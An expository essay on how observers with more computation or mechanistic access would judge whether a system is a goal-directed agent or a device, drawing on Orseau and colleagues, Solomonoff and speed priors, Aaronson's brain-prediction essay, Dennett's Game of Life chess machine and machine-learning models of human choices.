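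This comparison is a little unfair, because the program could improve the agent hypotheses too, just as the brain scan could for the woman leaving her office. It might reveal which balloon the triangle is heading for, how often the triangle makes mistakes, and which way it goes when two moves are equally good. An agent hypothesis that included all this would also have a loss of zero. The evidence could then no longer separate the mixtures, and the verdict would depend entirely on the weights the observer had given the two perfect hypotheses. Orseau and colleagues' test doesn't allow an agent hypothesis to specify how the triangle breaks ties, but it allows a device hypothesis to specify any move. Some of the device hypothesis's advantage comes from this rule and has nothing to do with whether the triangle has a goal.

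The new device hypothesis changes the observer's verdict, but it doesn't change the relative probabilities of the four balloons within the agent mixture. An observer who was nearly certain that the triangle was a device could still tell us that, if it is an agent, it is going to the magenta balloon. The observer would lose this information only by deleting hypotheses that had become improbable.

### Letting the triangle change its mind

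Better hypotheses about goals move the verdict the other way, toward agent. An example is the path where the triangle turns away from one balloon and goes to the green one. The device mixture loses 64.49 nats on this path. The agent mixture loses 92.14 if each hypothesis has to keep the same goal throughout, because half of the journey then looks like a long series of mistakes. With goals fixed in this way, the odds are about a trillion to 1 that the triangle is a device.

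Orseau and colleagues then let the goal change partway, since psychologists had pointed out that people often do this. At step *t*, the observer gives probability *t*/(*t* + 1) to the triangle keeping its current goal and spreads the remaining 1/(*t* + 1) over the available goals. This lowers the agent mixture's loss to 30.30 nats, and the odds that the triangle is an agent become about 700 trillion to 1.

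An observer who could assume a new goal at every step without penalty could explain any path, so changes of goal must carry a penalty. For a change at step 30, it is about ln 31 + ln 4, or 4.8 nats. Here, assuming a change reduces the loss by 61.84 nats, so it is clearly justified. If the triangle never changes its goal, allowing for the possibility adds at most ln(*t* + 1) to the loss, which is 4.6 nats after 100 steps.

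The observer also continually estimates which balloon the triangle is after. For much of the early path, it rules out the magenta balloon but can't tell which of the others is the goal. After the triangle changes direction, the observer becomes sure of the green balloon only when the triangle has entered the middle corridor. A person watching would probably be uncertain at the same points.

A more capable observer can therefore reclassify an agent as a device, or a device as an agent, depending on which hypotheses it has improved. Adding goals to the agent mixture can make it beat crude device hypotheses by an enormous margin, but a perfect device hypothesis would need a prior weight of only about 1 in 14 trillion to beat even the mixture that allows changes of goal. So an observer with a complete and usable account of the mechanism will tend towards "device" unless its agent hypotheses also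 become almost perfect.

### When the rival is random chance

This conclusion depends on making agents and devices compete. In *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024) instead compare the goal hypothesis with random choice. For each level of success a system could achieve at some goal, they take the most random policy that achieves it. They then pick the one that best predicts the system and measure how much better it predicts than guessing.

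For example, a mouse can go towards some cheese or away from it. If it goes towards the cheese with probability 0.8, the best-fitting policy has an average loss of 0.50 nats. Guessing has an average loss of 0.69 nats, so the mouse's score is the difference, 0.19. A mouse that always goes towards the cheese scores 0.69, the highest possible score for a single choice between two options. Scanning either mouse's brain cannot lower its score.

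A stronger observer could still raise the score. When nobody knows the system's goal, MacDermott and colleagues search a class of possible goals for the one with the highest score. Their algorithm may miss that goal and give a score that is too low. A better search or a larger class of goals can therefore make a system look more goal-directed, but never less.

They show why this matters with a simulated agent that has to reach a goal region on a 4-by-10 grid without falling off a cliff. As they enlarged the region from one square to as many as four in each direction along the edges, the agent's score for the official goal fell, because more policies would have done well at it. But the agent always went to the nearest squares in the region. When the search included other goals, it found the narrower goal of reaching those squares, and the score stayed high.

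If we go too far in this direction, we run into the lectern problem again. With a rich enough class of goals, every deterministic system gets the maximum score with respect to its own actions, so a Martian who measured the stockbroker against his exact finger movements would learn nothing from the result. MacDermott and colleagues avoid this by measuring goals over variables other than the actions. They also suggest that researchers who could reverse engineer a neural network might find out which variables it is trying to affect. On this view, mechanistic access helps the observer find the right goal.

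More computing power could also matter when agents reason about each other. Rajcic and Søgaard imagine two mice competing for the same cheese. If one sees the other walking away from it, it has to decide whether the other is bluffing or just has a poor sense of smell, and each mouse's best move depends on how the other reasons. The calculations Rajcic and Søgaard consider grow exponentially with the number of possible decisions. People deal with each other like this all the time, so an ordinary observer might fail to measure their goals where a far more powerful one could succeed. Rajcic and Søgaard warn that failing to measure something isn't evidence that it is absent.

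### Observers who already know everything about the behaviour

In McGregor and colleagues' framework, the observer has a complete model of how the system would respond to any sequence of inputs over any number of trials, so more behavioural data can't improve it. Every system fits some goal, usually many, and the framework doesn't rank these interpretations against each other or against a mechanical description. A stronger observer therefore can't change the result. McGregor and colleagues acknowledge the lack of a ranking as a limitation.

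They point out that their result also challenges Orseau and colleagues, because it leaves no behaviour that only agents show. The observer in the grid gets a clear answer because it considers only four goals. Suppose that, after reading the triangle's program, it added a fifth goal of making exactly the moves that the program specifies. This agent hypothesis would have zero loss, like the perfect device hypothesis, and could win if the observer gave it enough weight. Nobody would take that as evidence that the triangle was an agent, but to exclude the fifth goal we need a reason to reject silly goals, and the behaviour doesn't provide one.

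An observer who can intervene may be able to narrow down the goal. According to *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026), behavioural experiments can in principle identify an agent's goal if the observer can see everything relevant and put the agent in environments the observer designs. But the agent must also pursue its goal optimally and generalise perfectly to new environments, which people don't do. Even then, the observer has to assume from the start that the system is an agent.

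According to Abel and colleagues, whether a more capable observer would classify the triangle differently depends on the principle we choose for picking out meaningful goals, and predictive usefulness is only one option. If we choose it, as Orseau and colleagues do, reading the triangle's program can lead an observer to classify it as a device. If the principle isn't based on prediction, the program may be irrelevant. *A "good regulator theorem" for embodied agents (2025)* describes an observer who uses this second kind of principle and has decided to treat a system as an agent with a particular goal, perhaps because the observer designed it. For example, a roboticist who knows every line of a robot's code can still describe the robot by what it is supposed to achieve.

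Abel and colleagues argue for their position philosophically and don't offer a formal proof. They also say it is unclear which principles for choosing a frame are defensible.

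## An observer with a full brain scan and unlimited computing

The device hypotheses in the grid were simple tables of reactions. Orseau and colleagues also describe a much larger mixture of every device that a computer program can describe, including a complete simulation of a person's brain. Whether an observer with this mixture would classify people as devices depends on how many bits it takes to describe a brain and whether the observer's hypothesis has to include those bits.

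### A prior over every program

The mathematician Ray Solomonoff proposed this kind of mixture in 1964 as a general way to predict sequences. The observer picks a programming language, and each hypothesis is a program in that language that predicts the next move. A program ℓ bits long gets a prior weight of 2^(−ℓ), the chance of producing it by flipping a coin for each bit.

The mixture's total loss exceeds that of any program in it by at most ℓ bits. (A bit is about 0.69 nats.) So if some 1,000-bit program predicted a person perfectly, the observer would lose at most 1,000 bits over that person's life, even without knowing in advance which program it was. No computer, however fast, can calculate the mixture exactly, so "unlimited computing" here means more than a very large computer.

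### An interpreter for agents

A program can be short in one language and long in another, so the weights depend on the observer's choice of language. The invariance theorem limits how much this matters. We can run a program written in one general-purpose language on a machine that accepts only another by putting an interpreter in front of the program to translate it. If the interpreter is *c* bits long, anything that takes ℓ bits in the first language takes at most ℓ + *c* bits in the second.

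Orseau and colleagues apply this to agents. Someone could write a program that takes the description of a goal, works out the best moves, and outputs the same probabilities as the agent hypothesis with that goal. This program, an interpreter for agents, also counts as a device because it maps histories to probabilities. Describing an agent as a device therefore takes at most *c* extra bits, where *c* is the length of the interpreter, which is the same for every goal.

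The device mixture's loss can therefore exceed the agent mixture's by at most *c* bits, so the evidence can never favour "agent" by more than 2^*c* to 1. If the observer considers only sensible goals, the evidence for "device" has no such limit, and it will grow indefinitely if a device hypothesis keeps predicting even slightly better. If the observer also allows silly goals, such as doing exactly what a certain program would do, then any deterministic device can be rewritten as an agent too, with a nearly fixed number of extra bits, and the evidence can't strongly favour either side.

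The verdict depends on the difference between the two totals, so if that difference never outgrows the constant, the bias from the observer's prior never goes away. Orseau and colleagues say this bias quickly vanishes as evidence comes in, which is true of the predictions, since 1,000 bits spread over a million moves is a thousandth of a bit per move. Suppose one language has a built-in command for planning, so that its interpreter for agents takes only 20 bits, while another language needs 5,000. The odds in favour of "agent" could never exceed about a million to 1 in the first language, but could reach 2⁵⁰⁰⁰ to 1 in the second. The invariance theorem doesn't determine which language to use.

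The label "device" can also be misleading here. The winning program might consist of the interpreter, a statement of what the person wants, and a list of her habits. The test would count this program as a device, even though the observer is using her goals to predict her. With a mixture this large, we would have to look inside the winning program before concluding that the observer doesn't need goals.

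### With the scan and without it

A program that simulates a person's brain looks like a device. It has to include the laws of physics, a simulator that applies them, and the brain's initial state. The laws and the simulator are the same for everyone and could be fairly short, but the description of the brain's state is very long. In *The Ghost in the Quantum Turing Machine*, an essay on whether physics allows anyone to predict people, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson (2013) considers a figure of 10¹⁴ bits, or roughly one per synapse. He suspects that this is too low, but it already comes to about 40,000 bits for every second of an 80-year life.

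An observer who sees only the person's behaviour would have to write all those 10¹⁴ bits into the program, and each bit halves the program's weight. An observer who has the scan can supply it as an input, alongside what the person sees and hears. The prior penalises the length of the program but not the length of its inputs, so the bits in the scan do not reduce its weight. In formal terms, easy mechanistic access means that the observer can supply the details of the mechanism as an input.

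Suppose an observer with the scan watches a woman make 10,000 choices. Suppose also that a goal model takes 1,000 bits to describe and leaves 1 bit unexplained per choice, for a total of 11,000 bits. A simulator, together with the laws of physics, takes 6,000 bits to describe but with the scan leaves only 0.1 bits unexplained per choice, for a total of 7,000 bits. The observer would classify the woman as a device, with odds of about 2⁴⁰⁰⁰ to 1. Even if the simulator took a million bits to describe, it would overtake the goal model after about 1.1 million choices.

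For the observer without the scan, the simulation has to make up for 10¹⁴ bits by saving 0.9 bits per choice. That would take about 110 trillion choices, or 44,000 a second for 80 years. The observer might find a shorter device hypothesis that beats the goal model, perhaps one based on her habits, but it wouldn't be a simulation of her brain.

Aaronson also points out that an observer who tries to learn the right program from behaviour alone can make as many serious mistakes as the program has bits, and can never be sure of having found it. A person's program has more than enough bits that these mistakes could continue throughout an ordinary lifetime.

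The example assumes that the goal model stays at 1 bit per choice. The scan could also improve the agent hypotheses, as reading the triangle's program did, but the observer would need a decoder that finds goals in brain states. The classification would then depend partly on whether the decoder was longer than the simulator.

### Charging for time

So far, a hypothesis that takes a billion years to run has cost no more than one that takes a second. The speed prior changes this by dividing each program's weight by its running time. Filan, Hutter and Leike (2016), in *Loss Bounds and Time Complexity for Speed Priors*, give a program of length ℓ that runs for *t* steps a weight of

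2^(−ℓ) / *t*

which means that it costs ℓ + log₂ *t* bits. Doubling the running time costs the same as making the program one bit longer. The original version, which the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed in 2002, is a little different. Filan and colleagues show that it amounts, up to a constant factor, to 2^(−2ℓ)/*t*, so it counts every bit of length twice.

Predictors that use either version still make only logarithmically many mistakes on a sequence that some program can produce in polynomial time (a number of steps that grows no faster than a fixed power of the sequence's length). But the speed prior doesn't save the observer much computation. Filan and colleagues prove that, in general, no algorithm can compute either version in polynomial time, or even approximate it closely.

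The penalty for computing time is logarithmic, so it grows very slowly. Suppose the goal model needs 10¹⁰ steps for all 10,000 choices and the brain simulation takes 10²⁰ times longer, or 10³⁰ steps. The extra time adds log₂ 10²⁰, or about 66 bits, to the simulation's total, and this is added once rather than for each choice. The simulation was 4,000 bits ahead before the penalty, so it is still ahead by about 3,930 bits.

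The result is very different if the price grows in proportion to the computing, as an electricity bill does. The last column of this table charges one bit for every 10²⁰ steps:

| Hypothesis | Total bits if computing is free | Total bits with the speed prior | Total bits with a proportional price |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goal model | 11,000 | 11,033 | 11,000 |
| Simulation with the scan | 7,000 | 7,100 | about 10¹⁰ |
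| Simulation without the scan | about 10¹⁴ | about 10¹⁴ | about 10¹⁴ |

If the penalty for computation were proportional to the number of steps, the simulation with the scan would score better than the goal model only if one bit offset more than 2.5 × 10²⁶ steps. The speed prior would change which model scores better only if the two were within a few dozen bits of each other, so the goal model would still score worse than a slow model that predicts much better.

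Orseau and colleagues note that the speed prior also weakens the invariance theorem. Translating a program into another language can slow it down. If the translation squares the running time, a program that took 10³⁰ steps now takes 10⁶⁰, which adds about 100 bits beyond the length of the interpreter. The interpreter for agents also takes time to plan. Planning 100 moves ahead by checking every possible sequence, with four options per move, would take 4¹⁰⁰ steps and add 200 bits. The number of extra bits needed to describe an agent as a device is then no longer fixed.

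### When agents plan for free

Orseau and colleagues warn that if the observer penalizes only devices for computing time, and any device can also be represented as an agent, then "everything may look like an agent". Their agent hypotheses use the Bellman equation, which calculates the value of each move from the values of the moves that could follow it, and the observer doesn't penalize the time this takes.

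A slow device program can be redescribed as an agent with the contrived goal of doing whatever the program would do. Stating this goal takes about as many bits as the program. But running the program is now part of working out the agent's best move, and that computation adds no bits to an agent's description, so the redescription saves log₂ *t* bits. For the brain simulation, this would save 100 bits and change its classification from "device" to "agent" without changing the simulation.

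To correct this, they suggest giving a goal of length ℓ a prior weight of, for example, 2^(−2ℓ) instead of 2^(−ℓ). How well this works depends on which speed prior the observer uses, and they cite both without choosing. With Filan and colleagues' version, redescribing the 6,000-bit simulation as an agent would save 100 bits of running time but add 6,000 bits of length, so it would no longer be worthwhile. With Schmidhuber's version, the device's length already counts twice, so doubling the goal's length penalty only makes the two length penalties equal again, and the agent description still saves 100 bits.

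The correction also doubles the penalty on ordinary goals, including those that correctly explain someone's behavior. It would make more sense to penalize agent hypotheses for planning time. The observer would then penalize both kinds of hypothesis for the same thing, but would still have to choose the size of the penalty.

### Could anyone get such a scan?

So far we have assumed that a scan and a simulator could leave only 0.1 bits per choice unexplained. As of 2013, experiments were far from this. Aaronson describes one in which Soon and colleagues used brain imaging to predict which of two buttons people would press, at least four seconds ahead, with about 60 per cent accuracy. That reduces the uncertainty from 1 bit to about 0.97. Aaronson had once written a simple program that predicted people's key presses from their previous ones with about 70 per cent accuracy, which reduces it to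 about 0.88. The tasks were different, so the results aren't directly comparable, but it wasn't clear that the scanner provided much information that past behaviour couldn't.

Aaronson asks whether physics allows a machine to copy all the information in someone's brain that matters to their behaviour, leave them unharmed, and from then on give accurate probabilities for what they do. The condition about harm is necessary because killing someone would make their behaviour easy to predict. He also gives the machine access to what enters the brain through the senses and the blood, so that it doesn't have to predict the person's surroundings as well. He thinks nobody yet knows whether such a machine is possible.

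Quantum indeterminacy alone wouldn't make much difference. If quantum events in the brain sometimes tip a decision, even a perfect simulation can only give probabilities and will lose some bits. But no goal hypothesis can predict those events either. Aaronson compares this to a radioactive atom, whose decay we can't predict exactly but which nobody thinks is free. The 0.1 bits in the example could come from this kind of unpredictability.

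Chaos is a bigger problem if the observer scans the brain only once. In a chaotic system, small errors grow exponentially. If they doubled every second, each extra bit of precision in the scan would add only one second of accurate forecasting. Classical physics would in principle allow ever more precise scans, but quantum mechanics limits their precision. So the observer would have to simulate many possible brains that fit the scan and average the results.

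If the observer weights the possible brains correctly, their average prediction should still be at least as good as the goal model's, because the woman wants to go home in nearly all of them. But it may not be good enough to justify the simulation's length. In the example, the simulation does better than the goal model over 10,000 choices only if it leaves less than half a bit unexplained per choice. If chaos raised that to 0.9 bits, the goal model would do better for the first 50,000 choices. Scanning the brain again before each choice would avoid most of this problem, if the scans didn't disturb the brain.

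Aaronson is more interested in a limit that would affect even the probabilities. According to the no-cloning theorem of quantum mechanics, no physical process can copy an unknown quantum state. Measuring the state reveals only part of the information and usually disturbs the rest. If a person's decisions depended on such states, a scanner might have to damage the brain to learn about them. Aaronson speculates that some of these states, which he calls "freebits", might go back to the beginning of the universe without leaving any readable trace, so that nobody could know even the right probabilities.

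He remains sceptical of this idea himself. It would be refuted if microscopic events couldn't affect the firing of neurons within a reasonable time, perhaps ten seconds but not a year. It would also be refuted if those events had other large effects, because the predictor could measure those instead. The cosmic microwave background, the faint radiation left over from the early universe, might carry such states into the brain, but then a person deep in a mine would presumably not be free while down there.

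A critic of an earlier discussion of this idea said that using the no-cloning theorem to show that people are unpredictable was like hiring the world's most powerful lawyer to get out of a parking ticket. There are already plenty of ordinary reasons why nobody can predict a brain. Aaronson answers that imaginary technology can overcome any practical obstacle, so only a law of physics can rule out prediction. He is right about an imaginary observer, but the critic is right about any observer that somebody might build.

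A lot depends on whether the brain has what Aaronson calls a "clean digital abstraction layer", meaning a set of large-scale features that store everything relevant to memory and thought and work like an ordinary computation, with smaller-scale events affecting them only as random noise. If this layer exists, the observer can scan those features and ignore the quantum states. Aaronson quotes a review by the neuroscientist Haim Sompolinsky, who doubts that microscopic fluctuations play any role in thinking but accepts that we can't rule out that they affect some choices.

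Even if freebits existed, they would provide little support for the agent hypotheses. Aaronson raises an objection to his own view in which a deterministic AI converses as well as a person and breaks ties between equally good options by consulting the movements of a gerbil in a box. If the gerbil is unpredictable in the relevant sense, so is the AI, and removing the gerbil would take away the AI's freedom. Aaronson replies that the gerbil is easy to separate from the AI's intelligence, whereas the source of a brain's unpredictability may not be so easy to separate from the rest of the brain. But the gerbil makes the AI harder to predict under every hypothesis, whether or not it mentions goals, and doesn't change what the AI is trying to do.

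### People who hear the forecast

People can also defy a prediction. Suppose the observer has to announce the probability that a woman will turn left, and she is determined to prove it wrong. If the announced probability is more than one half, she turns right, and otherwise she turns left. The observer therefore always gives a probability of at most one half to what she does, so it loses at least 1 bit every time, however much scanning or computing it does. That is as bad as the goal model in the earlier example.

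Aaronson doesn't think this makes anyone unpredictable. The observer can seal its forecast in an envelope and let her open it after she acts. It needs only somewhat more computing than she uses herself, not an unlimited amount.

The simulation can also treat the announcement as another thing the woman hears and privately compute her response. An agent hypothesis in which she wants to prove the forecaster wrong can do the same with much less computation.

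## A chess computer built inside the Game of Life

The Game of Life is a toy world whose whole state is visible to a predictor and whose only law can be stated in three sentences, so none of Aaronson's worries about copying a brain apply. In *Real Patterns*, Dennett imagines a chess-playing computer inside this world. He uses it to explain why an observer who could predict every part of the machine exactly might still prefer to treat it as a player who wants to win.

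### One rule for every cell

The mathematician John Conway invented the Game of Life, which has no players in the usual sense. It runs on a grid of square cells, each either on or off, and time advances in steps called generations. If exactly three of a cell's eight neighbours are on, the cell will be on in the next generation. If exactly two are on, it stays as it is. Otherwise, it will be off.

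Under this rule, three live cells in a row turn into three in a column and back again, forever. A five-cell shape called a glider reappears every four generations, one square further along a diagonal. Strictly speaking, nothing moves, because the cells only switch on and off in place, but following the glider is much easier than following the cells. Another shape, the eater, destroys a glider that hits it and then returns to its original form.

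Streams of gliders can carry signals, which makes it possible to build a general-purpose computer, which can run any program, including one that plays chess. Dennett relied on a proof of this, and on the writer William Poundstone's estimate that a self-reproducing machine containing such a computer would need about 10¹³ cells. If each cell were a millimetre wide, the screen would be three kilometres across.

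People have since built working computers in Life. Rendell's *A Universal Turing Machine in Conway's Game of Life* describes one from 2010 that can imitate any other computer. LifeWiki's *Universal computer* lists several more, including a 32-bit processor from December 2024. Hackaday's *Building a Working Game of Tetris in Conway's Game of Life* (2017) describes a version of Tetris with all seven shapes and a preview of the next piece. A chess computer would run a different program but work on the same principles.

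### Three ways to predict the next move

An observer taking the physical stance applies the rule to every cell in every generation and is never wrong. Dennett estimates that predicting one chess move this way means following a few trillion cells through a few hundred thousand generations, or very roughly 10¹⁸ cell updates. His estimate now looks far too low. Nicolas Loizeau's 8-bit computer, described in *Building a computer in Conway's game of life*, takes 2,003,880 generations to execute one instruction. If a chess program on a similar machine needed a million instructions per move, each move would take two trillion generations.

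The observer can instead treat the machine as a computer, ignore the cells, and follow the chess program one instruction at a time. This takes far less computation but is slightly risky. If stray debris drifts in and breaks the machine, an observer who follows only the program won't predict the failure.

The third way is to look at the position on the chessboard and work out a good move. Debris can spoil this prediction too, and so can a program that plays badly. Even when the program plays well, there may be several good moves. Dennett remarks in a footnote that the intentional stance can usually rule out only ninety per cent of the legal moves. If there are 30 legal moves, that leaves three, and choosing among three equally likely moves takes 1.6 bits. Without the stance it would take 4.9. (Programs trained on human games can do better than this with human players.)

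One of Loizeau's programs shows how much simulation a predictor can skip. It finds the greatest common divisor of 8 and 6 by repeated subtraction, which takes 38 instructions, or about 76 million generations. Anyone who knows what the program is for can predict that it will display 2. They don't need to attribute any desires to it, so predicting a system without simulating its physics doesn't always require attributing goals to it.

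Some shortcuts also work at the level of cells. Rendell ran his machine with Hashlife, an algorithm that stores what happened to blocks of cells and reuses the answer when the same block turns up again, while still predicting exactly. Prediction from the physical stance can therefore take much less computation than updating every cell in turn, though nobody knows a general way to skip the chess calculation.

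### A description shorter than the list

Dennett counts a pattern as real if some description of the data is shorter than listing it bit by bit, whether or not anyone has found that description. His simplest example is a picture of 900 black or white dots, arranged in vertical stripes with some dots the wrong colour. Listing every dot takes 900 bits.

Suppose that describing the stripes takes 50 bits and that a random quarter of the dots are wrong. Giving the position of each wrong dot takes about 10 bits, or 2,250 bits for all 225, which is more than the 900 bits of the plain list. But a code that gives each dot a 0.75 probability of fitting the stripes needs 0.415 bits for each of the 675 dots that fit and 2 bits for each of the others, about 730 in all. Adding the 50 bits for the stripes makes 780, which is less than the plain list, so the pattern is real even though our first description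 of it was too long. If half the dots were wrong, no code based on the stripes would save anything.

Gładziejewski (2025), in *Real patterns, the predictive mind, and the cognitive construction*, gives an even smaller example, the string 0110111001101110. He adds the length of each description to the number of bits it gets wrong:

- "01" eight times: 2 + 10 = 12 bits
- "01101111" twice: 8 + 2 = 10 bits
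- The whole string: 16 + 0 = 16 bits

He concludes that the second is the best of the three candidates. But the string is exactly "01101110" written twice, and describing it that way takes 8 bits and makes no mistakes. Dennett would say this pattern was in the data all along, even though it isn't one of the candidates.

If the chess machine's 10¹³ cells run for 300,000 generations, listing their history takes 3 × 10¹⁸ bits. The starting state and the rule determine that whole history and take only about 10¹³ bits, and a blueprint of the machine would be shorter still. Adding that the machine wants to win wouldn't shorten this description. So an observer who wants the exact history has no reason, based on description length alone, to mention goals.

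An observer who wants only the chess moves, without running the machine, can describe them in fewer bits by treating the player as having a goal. Listing one side's 40 moves takes about 196 bits, at 4.9 bits each. Knowing that the player is trying to win reduces this to about 63 bits, a saving of about 133 bits per game. If it takes 1,000 bits to state the goal and explain how to find good moves, the total saving exceeds that after eight games.

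The observer also needs a dictionary matching streams of gliders to chess moves. With a long enough dictionary, an observer could read a game of chess into almost any changing grid, so the dictionary's length has to count as well. According to the website Geometry Matters, the philosopher Tyler Millhouse argues that the more complex an interpretation a pattern requires, the less real the pattern is likely to be. The dictionary for Dennett's machine could be fairly short, because the same streams would stand for the same moves in every game.

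### When the worse predictor earns more

Dennett thinks it sometimes makes sense to use a less accurate description. He imagines two people, Jones and Brown, betting on what comes next in some data. Jones uses a simple pattern and accepts many errors. Brown has found some order in what Jones calls noise, so he makes fewer errors but works harder for each prediction.

Suppose that every bet wins or loses one coin:

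| | Jones | Brown |
|---|---|---|
| How often he is right | 70% | 95% |
| Average gain per bet | 0.40 coins | 0.90 coins |
| Time per prediction | 1 second | 10 seconds |
| Average gain per minute | 24 coins | 5.40 coins |

Jones earns more than four times as much as Brown despite making worse predictions. If an error cost three coins instead of one, Jones would lose 0.20 coins per bet on average, while Brown would still gain 0.80. Brown would also do better if the casino offered only one bet a minute, because Jones's speed would no longer help.

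Dennett says that both patterns are real and that the choice between them depends on how dangerous errors are and how much effort the observer can spare. A much more capable predictor can spare more. If Brown could calculate as quickly as Jones, he would earn 54 coins a minute and have no reason to use the simpler pattern. Dennett accepts that physical predictions are more accurate than intentional ones, and objects only that their computational burden is "usually unbearable".

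### Which move, and who will win?

The observer has so far been predicting moves, but often we only want to know the result, and the player's goal can be much more useful for predicting that. In *Belief in Intelligence*, the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky asks what he is predicting when he says that Garry Kasparov, a former world champion, is a better chess player than an ordinary grandmaster, "Mr. G". He can't predict either man's moves, and his best guess in any position would be the same for both, but he can predict that Kasparov will win the game. Similarly, a passenger in a strange city may not know which way the friend driving will turn at each junction but still be confident that they will reach the airport.

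One reader objected that a pinball will also end up in the hole at the bottom, however unpredictably it bounces. Another answered that if we know the chances of each bounce, we can work out where the ball will end up. That doesn't work for Kasparov, because Yudkowsky would give the same probabilities to Kasparov's moves as to Mr. G's, and a game pieced together from those probabilities would favor neither player. He expects Kasparov to win because he knows that Kasparov is trying to win and is good at it.

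That doesn't make this kind of prediction a sign of great intelligence. As a third reader pointed out, we can predict that a thermostat will keep a room at 20 degrees without knowing when it will switch on the heating.

Kasparov came up again as an example in 2019, when Charlie Steiner was defending the view that people have no single true set of wants. His critic said that a predictor using a mechanical model would find it hard to predict that Kasparov would beat a randomly chosen opponent, unless it was as good at chess as Kasparov. Such a predictor has to work out his moves, while someone who knows only that he wants to win and plays very well can skip nearly all of that. That person needs far less computing than Kasparov himself, much as Dennett's Earthling needed far less than the Martian to predict Mr Gardner's arrival.

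The critic admitted that one could also predict a Kasparov win from past results, which contain no information about what anyone wants. Answering an easy question about the result therefore doesn't always require attributing a goal to the players. But past results, like the noughts-and-crosses player's table of moves, would be a poor guide if the rules were reversed.

Dennett's machine plays against itself, so knowing that it wants to win doesn't tell us which side will. But suppose that White is a strong program and Black is a weak one, and that each needs a million instructions per move. The predictor pays one bit for every 10⁸ steps of computing. Over a game of 80 moves, 40 for each side, its average costs in bits are as follows, if we ignore debris and the small effort of looking for good moves:

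| Method | Computing | Loss on White's 40 moves | Loss on the result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cell by cell, at Dennett's 10¹⁸ updates per move | 8 × 10¹¹ | 0 | 0 |
| Running both programs | 0.8 | 0 | 0 |
| White is strong and wants to win | about 0 | 63 | 0.47 |

The last figure assumes that the predictor correctly gives White a 90 per cent chance of winning. The predictor should run the programs to predict the moves, with a penalty of 0.8 bits, and use the goal to predict the result, with a penalty of 0.47 bits. The same predictor watching the same game therefore treats White as a device when predicting moves and as an agent when predicting the result.

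### Wanting in several pieces

Steiner also considered that a model of a person might use several psychological parts, sometimes reinforcing and sometimes opposing each other, to explain what we normally explain by "wants". For the woman leaving her office, the parts might be tiredness, hunger, a habit of turning left and a dislike of rain. The model could even predict that she will *say* she wants to go home, although nothing in it represents wanting.

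Such a model could need less computing than a physics simulation and predict more accurately than a goal model. In the earlier example of 10,000 choices, the goal model took 11,000 bits and the brain simulation took 7,000, or about 10¹⁰ if the total also counts computing in proportion to the amount used. Suppose the model with several parts takes 3,000 bits to describe, leaves half a bit unexplained per choice, and runs quickly. Its total is 8,000 bits, so it would do worse than the simulation if computing isn't counted and better than both other models if it is.

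The philosopher Paul Churchland expects something like this to happen. He thinks neuroscience will find a pattern so much better than beliefs and desires that people will abandon them, except perhaps in daily life. Dennett agrees that this could happen, but suggests he would bet against it at the right odds.

Orseau and colleagues' comparison would class Steiner's model as a device hypothesis because the model doesn't state a goal. But we could also treat hunger and the dislike of rain as small goals whose importance changes from one evening to the next, rather like the triangle switching balloons. The model would then be an agent hypothesis that made the same predictions, so whether the woman counted as an agent or a device would depend on how we labelled the parts.

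Steiner's critic granted that a model like this might work, given enough computing, but doubted that it could predict how people cleverer than the predictor would fare. A multi-part model of Kasparov would need a part that plays chess, and the predictor would have to run it. That might be worthwhile for predicting his moves, but it would usually take less computing to predict the result by assuming that he wants to win.

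In *Relative Abstracted Agency*, Audere suggests measuring how much a predictor should treat something as an agent by comparing the value of one more bit about the thing's goals with that of one more bit about its physical state. If the predictor knows the state of every cell in the Life machine and has unlimited computation, neither bit helps, because it can work out the answer without them. But if its computation is limited and it only has to say who will win, being told that White is trying to win could still save it 80 million instructions, even though it already has the exact rules.

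In *Vingean Agency*, Abram Demski describes a kind of agency that disappears when the observer understands more than the agent or calculates better. He sees very little of it in ants, because he already knows how they find the food in his house. He still usually thinks of them as simply finding the food, since that takes less computation.

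## Trained models that predict human choices

Nobody has built a predictor like Nozick's Martians, but researchers have trained neural networks on millions of human choices and compared them with theories that treat people as pursuing goals. The networks have data only on behaviour, not on brains, so the comparisons show how much assuming that people have goals helps an observer with far more behavioural data than a person could study.

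### Ten thousand gambles

Peterson, Bourgin and colleagues (2021), in *Using large-scale experiments and machine learning to discover theories of human decision-making*, asked people to choose between two gambles in each of 9,831 problems, over 30 times as many as in the largest earlier dataset. The theory of expected utility is an agent hypothesis about such choices. It supposes that a payoff of *x* is worth *u*(*x*) to people, and that they usually choose the gamble that is worth more on average. The probability of choosing a gamble is then proportional to

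exp(η × Σ *u*(*xᵢ*)*pᵢ*)

where *pᵢ* is the probability of payoff *xᵢ*, and η measures how consistently people choose the more valuable gamble. Suppose a woman can have $4 for certain or a 50 per cent chance of $10, and *u* is the square root. The certain $4 is worth 2 and the gamble about 1.58, so with η = 2 the theory predicts that she will take the $4 with probability 0.70.

Economists usually propose a shape for *u* themselves. Peterson and colleagues instead trained a network to find the shape that predicted best. They did the same for prospect theory, in which people also distort the probabilities. At the other extreme, they trained an unconstrained network that maps all the payoffs and probabilities directly to a choice, which makes it a device hypothesis. They tested the models on problems that the models hadn't trained on:

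| Model | What it assumes | How often it predicted the majority's choice |
|---|---|---|
| Expected utility, learned | One utility function | 81.41% |
| Prospect theory, learned | One utility function and one way of distorting probabilities | 82.33% |
| Mixture of theories | Two of each, combined differently for different pairs of gambles | 84.15% |
| Unconstrained network | Almost nothing | 84.81% |

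The unconstrained network beat expected utility by 34 problems in every 1,000, and the mixture of theories came within seven problems of the network. On mean squared error, Peterson and colleagues' main measure, the mixture did slightly better than the network, and it needed less data.

Most of the device hypothesis's lead therefore disappears if people's values can depend on what is on offer. This is a bit like letting the triangle switch balloons, but it makes it harder to tell what people value. One of the mixture's utility functions counts losses more heavily than gains and the other doesn't, and the model relies on one or the other depending on the pair of gambles. When one gamble is better in every outcome, the model gives the worse one a fixed probability of being chosen, learned from the data, without using values at all.

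With only as much data as earlier studies had, the networks tended to predict less accurately than theories devised by people. Two earlier projects had tried to combine the strengths of both. In *Cognitive Model Priors for Predicting Human Decisions* (2019), researchers trained a network on artificial choices generated from a psychological theory, then adjusted it using a much smaller set of real ones. *Predicting human decisions with behavioral theories and machine learning* (2019) describes a system that gives a learning algorithm a theory's prediction as one of its inputs, and recommends starting from a good descriptive theory when data are limited.

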